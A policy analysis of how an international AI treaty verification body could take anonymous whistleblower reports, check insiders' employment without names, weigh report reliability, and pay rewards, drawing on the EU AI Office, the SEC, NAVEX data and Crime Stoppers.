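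According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all reports, and they need the source's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to acknowledge each report within seven days and to give an update on the investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI, which puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers, helped draft the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. It also says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

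The deadlines are especially useful to an anonymous source, because nobody can phone her with news. Ines would know to log in after a week and again after three months. But she would have to remember her code or keep it hidden for up to six months.

A verification body under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues might be unable to keep a promise to protect a source's name, because it would have to share information with the United States and China. If it contacted the source through an anonymous mailbox, it would have no name to pass on, but it would still have to hand over the source's memo.

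The Commission does not state on the tool's public page how long the Office keeps reports or how many it has received. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how much a thief would find or tell whether AI workers trust the inbox enough to use it. Theft is a fair concern because the Commission's websites lost 340 gigabytes of data in March 2026.

Anonymity is especially important for users in the United States. They may report to the Office, but Blueprint for Free Speech points out that the Office cannot protect them from retaliation. Even in the EU, legal protection for people who report violations of the AI law began only in August 2026. Until then, sources had to rely mainly on the Office to keep their identities secret.

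The Office also has a complaint tool, which is open to people and organizations with no inside connection to an AI company. Complainants must give identification and contact details, which the European Commission says the Office needs to assess and handle the complaint properly. They receive a reference number to quote in later messages, but unlike a mailbox code, it refers to someone the Office has already identified. A third channel, for companies that build on another provider's AI model, also collects complainants' identification data, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

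The Office does not need contact details to ask questions, because its whistleblower tool lets it do that without them. It may want them because a complaint is a more formal procedure, or because a member of the public usually has less to fear than an employee. A verification body could make the same distinction by asking a rival company or a research group for a name while leaving the name field off the form for insiders.

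### New York's older portal

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's portal, anonymously if they wished (Clark, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, 2026). The RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, will let her take legal action against large developers that break its rules on disclosing safety measures and reporting incidents (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November, she also set up a unit to protect residents from harms caused by AI (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down*, 2026).

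The portal is much older than the appeal to AI workers. It opened to whistleblowers of all kinds on October 2, 2019, and runs on open-source software, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* explains that, at launch, users had to download Tor and received a unique code for each complaint so that they could exchange messages with the office. A government office has offered pseudonymous contact for seven years. But the office did not say at launch whether it would report any increase in complaints, so the portal's long history is poor evidence of how well it works.

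Requiring Tor protects sources who would otherwise use an ordinary browser at home without thinking about their IP address. But it may deter sources who have never used it, and installing it on a work laptop could attract the employer's attention. A verification body could require Tor and explain to sources, before they reach the form, how to use it on a personal device.

### How often anonymous sources come back

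The best available figures come from NAVEX, a company that sells systems for reporting misconduct. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) found that at the typical organization, sources returned to 31 percent of their anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26 percent the year before but below the peak of 36 percent in 2019. The middle half of organizations had rates between 19 and 42 percent.

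The sample covers 4,052 organizations, which together received 2.37 million named and anonymous reports. But all of them are NAVEX customers, and *Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2026) includes only those that received at least 10 reports during the year. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous reporting works, though the 31 percent figure does little to support that.

The figure is only a rough guide to how many questions a verification body would get answered. NAVEX counts a report if the source logged in again at least once, even if she only read a message. It also includes reports on which nobody had asked the source anything, so she had less reason to return.

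Suppose the body received 100 anonymous reports in a year and had questions about 40 of them. If 31 percent of those 40 sources came back and all of them answered, the body would get about 12 answers and miss about 28. It might not have gotten all of the missing answers even if it had known the sources' names, because a named source can also ignore an email.

AI insiders might behave differently from NAVEX's sources. The largest category of reports in NAVEX's data concerns workplace conduct, such as incivility between colleagues. An engineer who has risked her career to report a forbidden training run has a strong reason to check whether anything came of her report. But she may also be more afraid, and somebody could notice each time she connects to the mailbox.

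The body could reduce its need for a second contact by asking better questions the first time. GlobaLeaks lets an organization write a questionnaire in which one answer brings up further questions. If Ines had ticked a box for "unauthorized training run," the form could have asked for the hall and the dates, and inspectors would have had the missing fact on the first evening.

It could also give her a date to return, for example by asking her on the final screen to check the mailbox in ten days. The analysts would then have to read her report before that date. An email reminder would probably work better, but it would require her email address, which is the sort of identity data the mailbox exists to avoid.

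### When somebody is watching the source's computer

A mailbox protects messages only after they leave the source's computer. SecureDrop's design assumes that the computer has no malware. If Ines's government has installed a program that records her screen, it can read her memo before Tor or any encryption protects it. It can also capture her codename as she types it and then answer the analysts' questions in her place.

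Baker and colleagues make the same point about Tor and other standard tools for secure communication, which were not designed for people who are under video surveillance or whose computers have backdoors. A state could film an employee's keyboard. It could also block or alter her messages, so the body might never learn that she had tried to report.

Even on a clean computer, Tor mainly hides which site a person is visiting, and their internet provider can still see that they are using Tor. SecureDrop notes that the number of Tor users varies greatly between countries. If only two employees of a state AI project ever connected to Tor from home, investigators would have a short list of suspects without reading any messages. Tor Browser also leaves traces on a computer that an examiner could find later, although these would not normally show which sites the person had visited.

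These dangers vary greatly between sources. An employee of a private company who uses her own laptop in a country where many people use Tor could reasonably rely on a mailbox. A researcher in a secret state project probably could not, and the body may most need informants in such a project.

### Routine visits to a secured office

For people under close surveillance, Baker and colleagues suggest meeting in person. The verification body would control a small office near the AI developer's offices and secure it against cameras and listening devices. The agreement would require the developer to send many of its relevant employees there regularly for visits of equal length, whether or not they had anything to report.

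During a visit, an employee could talk privately with the body's staff, who could also ask her to check the developer's official declarations. Checking the declarations helps when an employee has seen a violation without knowing it. For example, an engineer might believe that her project was legal but notice that the declaration listed half as many chips as she worked with.

The declarations could contain trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues describe a way to show them to the employee without showing them to the body. The developer loads the relevant declarations onto a computer in the room. One representative from each side supervises, but neither can see the screen. The developer therefore cannot tell which entries she is reading, and the body learns only what she chooses to report.

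A developer might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The body could check the visitors against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know. Genuine employees in the group could also report the deception.

The visits would be manageable for a lab with 300 staff. If each person came for half an hour every three months, the body would need 600 hours of meetings a year. Baker and colleagues give the examples of Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker TSMC, which have around 100,000 employees each. At the same rate, either one would require 200,000 hours a year, or about 100 people holding meetings full time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest limiting visits mainly to the most relevant employees. Others could use Tor if nobody was watching them closely.

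Visits create an attendance list that someone could steal. But a list of all 300 employees does not show which of them are sources, and the lab already knows who its employees are. A foreign intelligence service might still want the list to find people to recruit, so the body should delete old lists.

The list becomes dangerous if the thief can match it with a dated report. A quarter has about 60 working days, so 300 visits average five a day. If an analyst's notes show that a report arrived on March 12, the thief has only about five names to consider. If the report also shows that its author was one of the 40 people who knew about the training run, the thief would usually find only one or two people on both lists. The body should therefore record the quarter in which a report arrived, but not the day. It should also avoid sending inspectors the morning after a visit, since the lab's managers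 know who went.

In a private conversation, the body's officer sees the source's face and may well learn her name, so her report is confidential rather than anonymous, even if he writes nothing down. The body could avoid this by putting a computer with an anonymous mailbox in the room and leaving each visitor alone with it for ten minutes. Ines could type her report on a machine her government had not touched, and nobody would know which visitor had used it. At her next visit she could enter her code and answer the analyst's question.

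This arrangement would also mostly solve the problem of sources never coming back, because the agreement would require them to return. But with visits every three months, the answer might arrive after a two-month training run had finished. More frequent visits would shorten the wait but take up more of the lab's working time.

Visits would not work if a state used only loyal staff. The state could also question everyone after they returned from the office. A source would then have to lie convincingly about having had an uneventful half hour, while employees who had disclosed nothing could tell the truth.

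### Cases that still require contact details

The hardest case for a mailbox is a source who is in danger and doesn't know it. Suppose the analysts learn that Ines's employer has identified her and plans to have her arrested on Friday. They can leave a warning in the mailbox, but she may not log in until next month. If they had her phone number, they could warn her that night.

The body could let each source leave an emergency contact. It should ask for a phone number or a trusted friend's address before asking for a name, because it only needs a way to reach her. Someone who steals the number could still use it to find her, and if her government monitors her phone, a call from the body could cause the arrest it was meant to prevent. The option therefore makes sense mainly for sources with a safe line, and the body should delete the contact once the danger has passed.

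People who report urgent threats may be fairly willing to identify themselves. In NAVEX's data for 2025, 7 percent of reports about an imminent threat to people, animals or property were anonymous, compared with 41 percent of reports about harassment. Many people reporting threats may have been bystanders or managers with little to fear from giving their names, so these figures are weak evidence that frightened insiders would give theirs.

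Relocation does require a legal name. A country cannot easily grant Ines asylum, or bring her children out with her, without knowing who they are. But she can give the names when she asks for help, through the same mailbox or during a visit. The body would then hold identity data for the few sources who need to move and would have no reason to collect it from the others in advance.

Urgency is a weaker reason to ask for contact details. If a forbidden training run will end in three days and the report does not identify the hall, inspectors who are already entitled to enter the building could search every hall instead of phoning the source. The body would need to reach the source quickly only for facts that inspectors could not find themselves, such as which of 50 data centers to visit.

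## Judging a report without knowing who sent it

An analyst who receives an unsigned report about a forbidden training run wants to know whether its author really works at the data center and whether the run is really happening. These are separate questions, because an engineer who works there can misread a schedule or lie about it, and an outsider can accurately repeat what an engineer told him. Knowing the author's name helps mainly with the first question. Inspectors and sensors can often test the claim directly, and the better those tests are, the less the verification body needs to know about the source.

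Most true reports will probably come from insiders. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied worked for the organization they reported. But a body that accepted reports only from confirmed employees would have turned away Harry Markopolos, an outsider in the sample who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

### What a confirmed job adds to the evidence

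A hypothetical example shows how much it could help to confirm that a source works at the site. Suppose the body receives 100 reports, of which 10 are true. Nine of the true reports and 27 of the 90 false ones come from people who can show that they work there. If the analysts keep only those 36 reports, 25 percent of them are true. Confirming employment triples the odds that a report is true, from 1:9 to 3:9, because a true report is three times as likely as a false one to come from a confirmed employee.

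Physical corroboration, such as a power reading that fits the report, could be much stronger evidence. Suppose such a reading turns up for 80 percent of true reports and 4 percent of false ones. Finding one would then multiply the odds that a report is true by 20, raising the probability from 10 to 69 percent. The last column of the table shows how many violations the body would find if it used all 20 of a country's yearly challenge inspections on a single kind of report.

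| What the analysts have | Odds multiplied by | Chance the report is true | Violations found in 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Confirmed employment | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| Physical corroboration | 20 | 69% | 14 |
| Both | 60 | 87% | 17 |

If the body could make only one check, it should look for physical evidence. But confirming the sender's employment helps it find about three more violations, with or without that evidence. Confirming employment stops mattering only when the evidence is nearly conclusive. If inspectors saw something a thousand times as likely under a true report as under a false one, the chance that the report was true would already be 99.1 percent, and confirmed employment would raise it to 99.7 percent.

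Multiplying the two factors assumes that the checks are independent, given whether the report is true. For example, false reports from employees must match the power readings no more often than false reports from outsiders. A dishonest engineer could break this assumption if she knew that a cooling test had raised the hall's power use and invented a training run to match. If corroboration multiplied the odds by only 10 for employees' reports, the two checks together would give a 77 percent chance that the report is true, instead of 87 percent.

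Analysts should also be careful about what they conclude when a source offers no proof of employment. In the example, only one of the 64 reports without proof is true, because every honest employee supplied proof. If half of those employees had been too frightened to supply it, about half of the true reports would have come without proof.

### Whether testing the claim is enough

The best argument for ignoring the source's identity is that the body mainly uses a report to decide where to look. If Ines, the data-center engineer, names a hall, the body can check it with a network tap or a power sensor, which will give the same reading whoever she is.

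A name would also let analysts look into Ines's motives, but that may not tell them much. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have held a grudge, and all of their reports succeeded. Learning that Ines had lost a promotion would give an analyst a reason to check her spreadsheet carefully, but he should do that whatever her motives are.

However, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based tests until researchers make substantial progress. For the first few years, the analysts might have little more than satellite images. These cannot show what a chip is computing, so a factor of 20 would then be optimistic.

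Some claims also involve little that can be measured. If a source reports that a manager told staff to falsify a safety test last spring, no sensor can confirm the conversation. The body could interview other staff and rerun the test to compare the results, but the source's credibility would matter much more than in Ines's case.

Testing a claim can also harm people at the site. Richter and Kusner warn that an inspection can itself suggest that someone there made a report. A hoax from an outsider could therefore set off a hunt for an informant among engineers who reported nothing.

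A quick employment check would at least help sort reports. A critic cited by Beri and Baker says the US Securities and Exchange Commission has had only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. At about 25,000 tips a year, each person would have 500 to 830 to read. A verification body with a similar backlog would benefit from knowing which reports came from employees, though it would not need their names for that.

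### Whether anonymous reports are less often right

Anonymous reports are common on company reporting lines. At the typical organization in NAVEX's data for 2025, 55 percent of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another provider, puts its share at 56 percent.

NAVEX also measures how often investigators find a report at least partly correct. In 2025 the median rate was 50 percent for named reports and 34 percent for anonymous ones, and the gap has barely changed since 2023. A company that ignored anonymous reports would still miss many that were at least partly correct. If 55 of every 100 reports were anonymous, investigators would confirm about 19 of them at these rates, along with 22 or 23 of the named ones.

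Even if the whole gap were due to reliability, a name would be fairly weak evidence. The odds that a named report is correct are about 1.9 times those for an anonymous one. A factor that size would raise a report's chance of being true from 10 percent to about 18 percent, a smaller increase than the hypothetical employment check gave.

Some of the gap may come from investigators being unable to ask follow-up questions. An investigator can phone a named source and ask which invoice she meant, but most anonymous sources never log in again. NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, which should remove the clearest cases, but an investigator who couldn't ask a question might still have marked the claim as unfounded. The exclusion also means that fewer than 34 percent of all anonymous reports end in a confirmed finding.

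People also report different things anonymously. The table shows six of the 24 subjects that NAVEX tracks, with rates for all reports pooled together.

| Subject of the report | Share anonymous | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of assets | 21% | 74% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
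| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

Investigators can often settle a claim about stolen equipment by looking at records, but a claim of discrimination may depend on what someone intended. If anonymous reports more often concern subjects that are hard to confirm, investigators could confirm fewer of them even if anonymous sources were just as reliable as named ones. Suppose half of all named reports concerned data privacy and half discrimination, while anonymous reports were split 20 to 80. At the rates in the table, investigators would confirm 53 percent of the named reports and 40 percent of the anonymous ones. Retaliation is an exception to this pattern, because most people who report it give their names, but investigators confirm only 16 percent of those reports.

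Comparing channels also suggests that anonymity itself isn't the main problem. At the typical organization, 71 percent of web reports and 50 percent of hotline calls are anonymous, yet investigators confirm 39 percent of web reports and only 33 percent of calls.

A forbidden training run uses electricity and leaves records, so a report of one is more like a report of missing equipment than a report of discrimination. The gap might therefore be smaller for an AI verification body than in NAVEX's data. But a government might hide the evidence, which is rarely a problem for reports to a company hotline.

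### How investigators treat unsigned reports

Investigators may discount an anonymous report before they have checked anything in it. Hunton and Rose (2011) gave 83 experienced members of corporate audit committees an allegation of financial misreporting by executives, and varied whether it was anonymous. Participants rated the anonymous version less credible and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. *External investigators’ follow-up intentions when whistleblowers report healthcare fraud* (Kaplan, Lanier and colleagues, 2020) also reports that experienced healthcare investigators were less inclined to follow up an anonymous report because they found it less credible.

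Professional duty may lead auditors to pursue an anonymous report even when they doubt it. *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) adapted the audit committee experiment for 47 chief audit executives and 47 deputies, who run companies' internal audits. They also found the anonymous report less credible but did not assign it significantly fewer resources. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. A verification body could encourage the same habit by having analysts rate a report's content before they learn whether the source has proved anything about herself.

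These experiments measured what investigators believed about fictional allegations, so they cannot show whether investigators are wrong to give anonymous reports less weight. An auditor who has found most anonymous tips fruitless has some reason to be skeptical of the next one.

Being able to talk to the source seems to help. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which investigators evaluated simulated whistleblower messages. They found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when the messages went only one way. When the investigator and the whistleblower could exchange messages, the difference was no longer statistically detectable, though a small one could remain. An anonymous mailbox might therefore make a source more believable as well as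 easier to question.

An unnamed source can also earn trust through a record of accurate reports. Dyer and Kim (2021), in *Anonymous Equity Research*, found that share prices react less to anonymous investment research than to signed research, but that the difference shrinks as an author builds a reputation for good work. Most whistleblowers report only once, so they have no such record. But an analyst could ask Ines to predict something he can check, such as when the hall's power use will next drop because the training run pauses to save its progress. A correct answer would be good evidence that she has access, and she would not have to identify herself.

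Whether the source saw the violation herself may matter less than analysts expect. Stubben, Burris and colleagues analyzed more than two million internal reports at American companies in *Not just hearsay and rumor* and found that managers were more likely to judge secondhand reports credible than firsthand ones. One possible reason is that people check a colleague's story before they risk passing it on. An employment check that admitted only the nine engineers with access to the schedule could exclude some useful sources.

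### Proving employment with a signed email

A source can use cryptography to prove that she works at a particular company without giving her name. One method uses a signature that mail servers already attach to outgoing messages to fight spam. The company's server signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that the company publishes online.

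A verification body could combine two existing designs. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes a prototype that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. It asks the user to email herself a random grocery list from work. Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, built software that proves facts about a signed email while keeping the rest of it hidden. Ines would use the combination as follows:

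1. At home, she opens the body's page in Tor Browser, and the page gives her a random grocery list.
2. At work, she emails the list to her personal address. Her employer's server signs the message automatically. The signature covers her address and a hash of the text.
3. At home again, she downloads the message. Her own computer checks the signature and calculates a proof that she has a validly signed message, that the sender's address ends in the company's domain, and that the text contains the list.
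4. She sends the body the proof and keeps the email.
5. The body checks the proof using the company's public key.

The grocery list stops impostors from reusing old mail. Without it, anyone who had ever received a message from the company could pass as an employee. The proof must also show that the company's domain appears in the real sender field, because an impostor could type a false "from" line into the body of a message.

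The calculation in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ines's computer turns all the checks into a long set of equations. The proof shows the body that she knows a message and signature that solve them, without revealing either. If two employees disclose the same domain and the same list, nobody can tell from the proof which of them made it. Londhe and colleagues took 4 to 33 seconds to produce a proof on a recent laptop, depending on the software and the size of the email, and less than 6 seconds to check one.

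In the Harvard prototype, the user uploads the whole email to a server, which then issues her a credential. An intruder on that server could read her email address, so the body would do better to have her generate the proof on her own computer.

Another tool, StealthNote, applies the same idea to Google accounts. An employee logs in, and Google returns a signed token containing a hash of her message. The token shows that somebody with a company account wrote the message, as Aztec's *StealthNote* explains. The tool proves this without revealing the token, which would identify her. Aztec checks the proofs and hosts the messages, so it can remove them, as *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* notes. A verification body would need to run such a service itself.

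If a manager ordered the training run by email, the email's cryptographic signature can also show that the message is genuine, no matter who supplies it. WikiLeaks uses such signatures to authenticate leaked mail, according to *KeyForge* (2019), which considers this a flaw because they authenticate stolen messages too. *KeyForge* proposes signatures that still stop spam but can't later prove that a stolen email is real. If mail providers adopted them, the body would lose a useful way to check documents.

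### How proofs of employment fail

The most serious problems arise because the employer runs the mail server and can keep a copy of everything Ines sends, including the grocery list. If a thief published the body's files with the list still in them, her managers could search their mail archive for it and find her within minutes. The body should delete the list as soon as the proof passes. It should also not ask for the email's exact time, which her managers could look up just as easily.

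Londhe and colleagues assume that mail servers are honest, but an employer can also sign any message it wants. A company that wanted to waste the body's inspections could create messages from hundreds of imaginary employees. A government might also interfere with the lookup of another organization's public key, since many domains do not protect those lookups. The body could reduce this risk by collecting companies' keys in advance from several countries. It would need an archive of keys anyway, because companies usually replace them every 6 to 24 months.

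Some insiders will have no suitable email. A secret state project, for example, could easily bar its staff from writing to outside addresses.

Other schemes replace the email with a digital credential, which somebody has to issue. In a group signature, any member can sign a message for the group without showing which member she is. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) explains that a group manager issues the credentials and can later reveal who signed. If the manager is Ines's employer, the scheme does not protect her from the people she fears.

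An anonymous credential can work without this power to unmask. According to the primer *Anonymous credentials*, the issuer typically checks the user's identity openly, and the user can then show the credential elsewhere without being recognized. But an employer that issues credentials could refuse a request or record who made it. The agreement could require employers to issue credentials to all staff on their first day, so that having one wouldn't suggest that someone planned to report.

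Several organizations could also issue credentials jointly. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes systems in which any k of n issuers can together create a valid credential. If the issuers were the employer, a labor union and a national regulator, and any two were enough, the union and the regulator could issue one to Ines despite the employer's refusal. They could also issue one to someone who had never worked there, so they would need a reliable staff list to check.

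All of these methods protect anonymity less well in small groups. A proof that Ines works for a company with 300 employees leaves 300 possible sources. A proof that she belongs to a project with 40 members would be more convincing, but it would also help her managers find her by narrowing their search. At a startup with five employees, even a proof of employment nearly identifies the source.

Someone who takes over an employee's mailbox, or buys access to it from her, can also pass the test. So can someone who resigned last year and kept a suitable email. The proof shows only that someone controlled an account at some point, so the body would have to judge from the report whether its author knows what an employee would know.

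Finally, one person could pose as several. If Ines sends herself three grocery lists, she can make three proofs that appear to come from three colleagues. The software could turn her address into the same code each time, so the body could spot repeats. But her employer knows all 300 addresses and could calculate the code for each one until it found hers. Mixing in a secret that only she knows would prevent this, but she could then choose a new secret for every report.

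Linkable ring signatures solve that problem if every employee already has a registered key. A ring signature shows that one member of a group signed, with no manager involved, and a linkable one also shows when the same member has signed twice. In *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, Yu, Jie and Li (2025) add a way to trace people who send malicious reports. A verification body should be wary of this addition, because anyone who can trace a malicious reporter might also be able to trace Ines, and a government could demand that they do.

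### Checking a badge without keeping the name

The body can get much of the same benefit by handing out random codes in person. An officer who takes no part in investigations checks a visitor's staff badge and asks a few questions about her workplace. If he is satisfied, he lets her choose one of many identical sealed envelopes, each containing a different random code, and he keeps no record of her name.

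Later, Ines submits her report and the code through the anonymous mailbox. The system marks the report "employment confirmed" and cancels the code. The analysts know the code but not who drew it, and even the officer who saw her face doesn't know which code she drew. Someone who stole the files would find only a list of used codes.

This method doesn't depend on the employer's mail server, and sources can understand it without trusting any mathematics. But Ines could give her envelope to somebody else, and an officer could sell envelopes to a rival company. Two officers could run the desk together and check each day that the number of envelopes handed out matched the number of visitors, which would catch careless theft. If the body later learned that an officer had accepted forged badges, however, it would have no names to recheck and would have to treat every code he gave out as doubtful.

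The desk also needs plenty of visitors. If Ines is the only person who takes an envelope in March, a confirmed report that month must be hers. Baker and colleagues propose compulsory visits to a secured office, which would largely solve this. If the body checked every visitor's badge at the door, any report typed on the computer inside would come from a confirmed employee, and the envelopes would be unnecessary.

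Trapp describes an online version of the same idea. The source connects to a checking server from her employer's network, using a technique that makes the connection look like a visit to an ordinary website. The server recognizes the company's IP address and returns a signed token that reads, "This anonymous user was recently seen inside Corporation X's network." This method works only for organizations large enough to have recognizable addresses, and a visitor on the office network could also get a token. Connecting from work would probably be reckless for a source in a closely watched state project, so the desk would be safer.

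### Planted reports

A rival state or company could send false reports to get foreign inspectors into a competitor's data center, or to use up the 20 inspections allowed each year before hiding a violation of its own. An operator might also plant a report about itself to learn what questions the analysts ask and how quickly inspectors arrive.

According to Trapp, Psst's experience suggests that outsiders seldom pose as insiders at large organizations, and that lawyers or journalists would later reject any fake reports. That is only mildly reassuring for a verification body, since governments have much more to gain from deceiving it.

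The number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, as Beri and Baker argue about false claims made for money. If false reports often led to penalties, a company might expect punishment even if it complied, and so have less reason to comply. If a rival added 100 false reports to the 100 reports in the earlier example, the share of true reports would fall from 10 to 5 percent, and a report with physical corroboration would be only about 51 percent likely to be true, down from 69 percent. An employment check would remove most of these false reports if the rival had no one inside the company, and the body could use either the email method or the sealed envelopes without storing a name.

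Asking for names would probably deter some liars, such as an employee with a grudge who fears being caught. The body could also use a name to learn that a source used to work for the accused company's main competitor, or had already sent three false reports about other firms. Linkable signatures could let it detect the repeated reports without names, but not the source's past employers.

Recording names would protect much less against false reports from an intelligence service. The service could recruit a real engineer, whose badge, job history and email account would all be genuine, or place its own officer under a false identity, as Russia allegedly tried to do at the International Criminal Court. The body would then have an accurate name, or a convincing false one, for the source of a false report.

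Requiring several people to report the same thing would make it harder to plant a false report, because a rival would need several accomplices who could each pass the employment check. In another part of the Harvard project, separate servers hold pieces of each encrypted report and release them only when enough reports carry the same company and subject tags. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of a subject. Two honest engineers who had heard the same false rumor would also count as a match. Waiting for a match would be a serious drawback for a verification body. If Ines were the only person willing to report a two-month training run, her report might stay sealed until the run was over. The body could instead let analysts read single reports immediately and treat a second independent one as additional evidence.

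The best protection against a report planted by a rival is evidence the rival doesn't control. A rival can script an engineer's testimony, but it would have more trouble making a hall full of chips draw the right amount of power for several weeks. If inspectors found nothing, the body would have used up one of its 20 inspections. A name on file would help it punish whoever sent the report only if the name was real and the person lived in a country willing to prosecute.

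## Paying a reward without a file of names

Paying a whistleblower without knowing her name is harder than questioning her or checking her report. A verification body can question her through a mailbox and test her report with sensors, but a reward has to reach a particular person. Payment also comes last, because the body owes nobody money until inspectors have confirmed a violation. By then it knows which few reports it has to pay for.

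### Why pay, and with whose money

Beri and Baker recommend rewards partly because experiments suggest that people report more often when they are paid. They also argue that the reward should rise with what the source stands to lose, which for an AI engineer could be a very well-paid career. Money may also attract invented reports. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the body can confirm an allegation independently.

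American financial regulators can pay whistleblowers generously because the money comes from violators. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no such income. If its Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures, but the treaty does not list fines among these powers. The regular budget comes from the Council's members, at first only the United States and China. Both must approve the budget, so either could refuse to fund rewards, and a government that expected to be accused would have a good reason to do so.

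The draft also requires each party to penalize its own companies for forbidden research, and a party could use part of any fines to reward sources. That would not help a source inside a state project, since a government is unlikely to fine itself.

Rewards can come from sources other than recovered money. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation uses government budgets to reward people who report serious violations, according to its explanation of the rules, *关于《上海市市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励实施办法（试行）》的政策解读*. South Korea can pay up to 200 million won (roughly $140,000) for a report that serves the public interest even if the state recovers nothing, Asia Business Daily reports. The Beijing Municipal Government's draft rules, *北京市市场监管领域违法行为举报奖励办法（征求意见稿）*, encourage online platforms and trade associations to set up their own reward funds.

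The verification body could ask governments to pay into a reserve when they join, so that none of them could later block a particular reward. Ten $1 million rewards a year would cost $10 million. AI companies could contribute too, provided they never saw the payment records.

Fixed rewards would also hide sources better than rewards set as a share of a fine. Suppose a lab pays a published fine of $50 million, and a stolen bank record shows a payment of $10 million to a lawyer for one of its engineers. Anyone who knows that rewards can reach 30 percent of a fine could connect the two. If every reward were $1 million, the amount would not reveal which case it was for.

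### How the SEC pays an unnamed source

The SEC, the US securities regulator, lets a source who wants a reward stay anonymous for years, but only if she has a lawyer. *Procedures for submitting original information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) sets out the steps.

Suppose Ines, the data-center engineer, were reporting securities fraud. She would fill in the SEC's complaint form, *Form TCR*, sign it under penalty of perjury and give it to her lawyer. The lawyer would check the form and send her information to the SEC under the lawyer's own name. *Form TCR* also requires the lawyer to look at a valid government document, such as her passport, and to keep the signed original.

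Ines would have to agree in advance that the lawyer would hand over that original within seven days if the SEC suspected her of knowingly lying. She could not withdraw this consent. SEC (2010) proposed the lawyer's identity check to deter false submissions.

If the case produced more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC would publish a notice, and Ines would have 90 days to claim an award. She would have to put her name on the claim form, and the SEC would verify her identity before paying her. All successful claimants would share 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

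The SEC's *Online TCR and Form TCR Supporting Statement* (2025) explains that some lawyers will have to keep the signed form for more than three years, because a source cannot claim a reward until the case has ended in a final judgment or order. During that time, a thief who broke into the SEC would find only the lawyer's name in Ines's report, but would then know to look for hers in the lawyer's files.

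Once the SEC has a whistleblower's name, it may have to disclose it. The confidentiality rule allows disclosure to a defendant when legal proceedings require it (FindLaw, 2025). The SEC can also share a whistleblower's identity with other authorities, including foreign ones.

The SEC's form asks sources to point out any document that could reveal who they are. That question would be worth copying whatever a verification body decided about names. Ines could have used it to warn the analysts about her spreadsheet before an inspector showed it to anybody.

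### How few people a reward concerns

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips and 48 award recipients, close to the 24,980 tips and 47 recipients of fiscal 2024. The total value of the awards fell from over $255 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), to just over $60 million. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the agency denied all 24 claims it decided, according to the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

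Dividing the 48 people by the 27,000 tips does not give a tip's chance of earning an award, because most of the 48 probably sent their tips years earlier. Several people can also share an award for one tip, and one person can send many tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000.

Still, the SEC rarely needs a name in order to pay. In fiscal 2025 it received 27,000 tips and made final decisions on about 320 claimants, granting awards to 48 and denying them to 275. It also collects more names than payment requires, because an anonymous source has to identify herself when she claims an award, even if the SEC then refuses to pay her.

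A verification body could avoid this by judging the report first and asking for a name only after approving a reward. In the earlier example, the body kept all 100 names a year for 15 years, and a four-month breach exposed about 1,533 people. If it kept only the names of the ten people a year whose true reports earned rewards, the same breach would expose about 153.

Those 153 would be the sources whose reports inspectors had confirmed, so they may be the ones a violator would most want to find. The possibility of a reward is therefore no reason for the body to ask everyone for a name at the start, but even a short list of paid sources could do great harm.

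### Payment by code number

Crime Stoppers programs have long paid people they cannot identify. *Tip Taking*, a set of training slides from the Office of the Texas Governor, gives the reasoning: "You cannot release information you don't possess."

In Britain, Crimestoppers' *Rewards for information* tells a caller to ask for a reward code during the first call. She calls back after eight weeks, quotes the code, and waits about another eight while the charity checks whether the police have charged anyone. If it approves a reward, she chooses a bank branch and a date. At the branch she quotes the code and receives up to £1,000 in cash, without signing anything or showing identification.

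A Los Angeles program adds a second code and an outside company. According to Crime Stoppers' *Payout Process*, the tipster gets one code with her tip and another after an arrest. She takes both to a check-cashing shop, with the instruction "Do not give your name or identification." The shop has only one set of codes and must confirm the pair with two board members, who hold both sets, so a shop employee could not use the shop's list to invent a claim.

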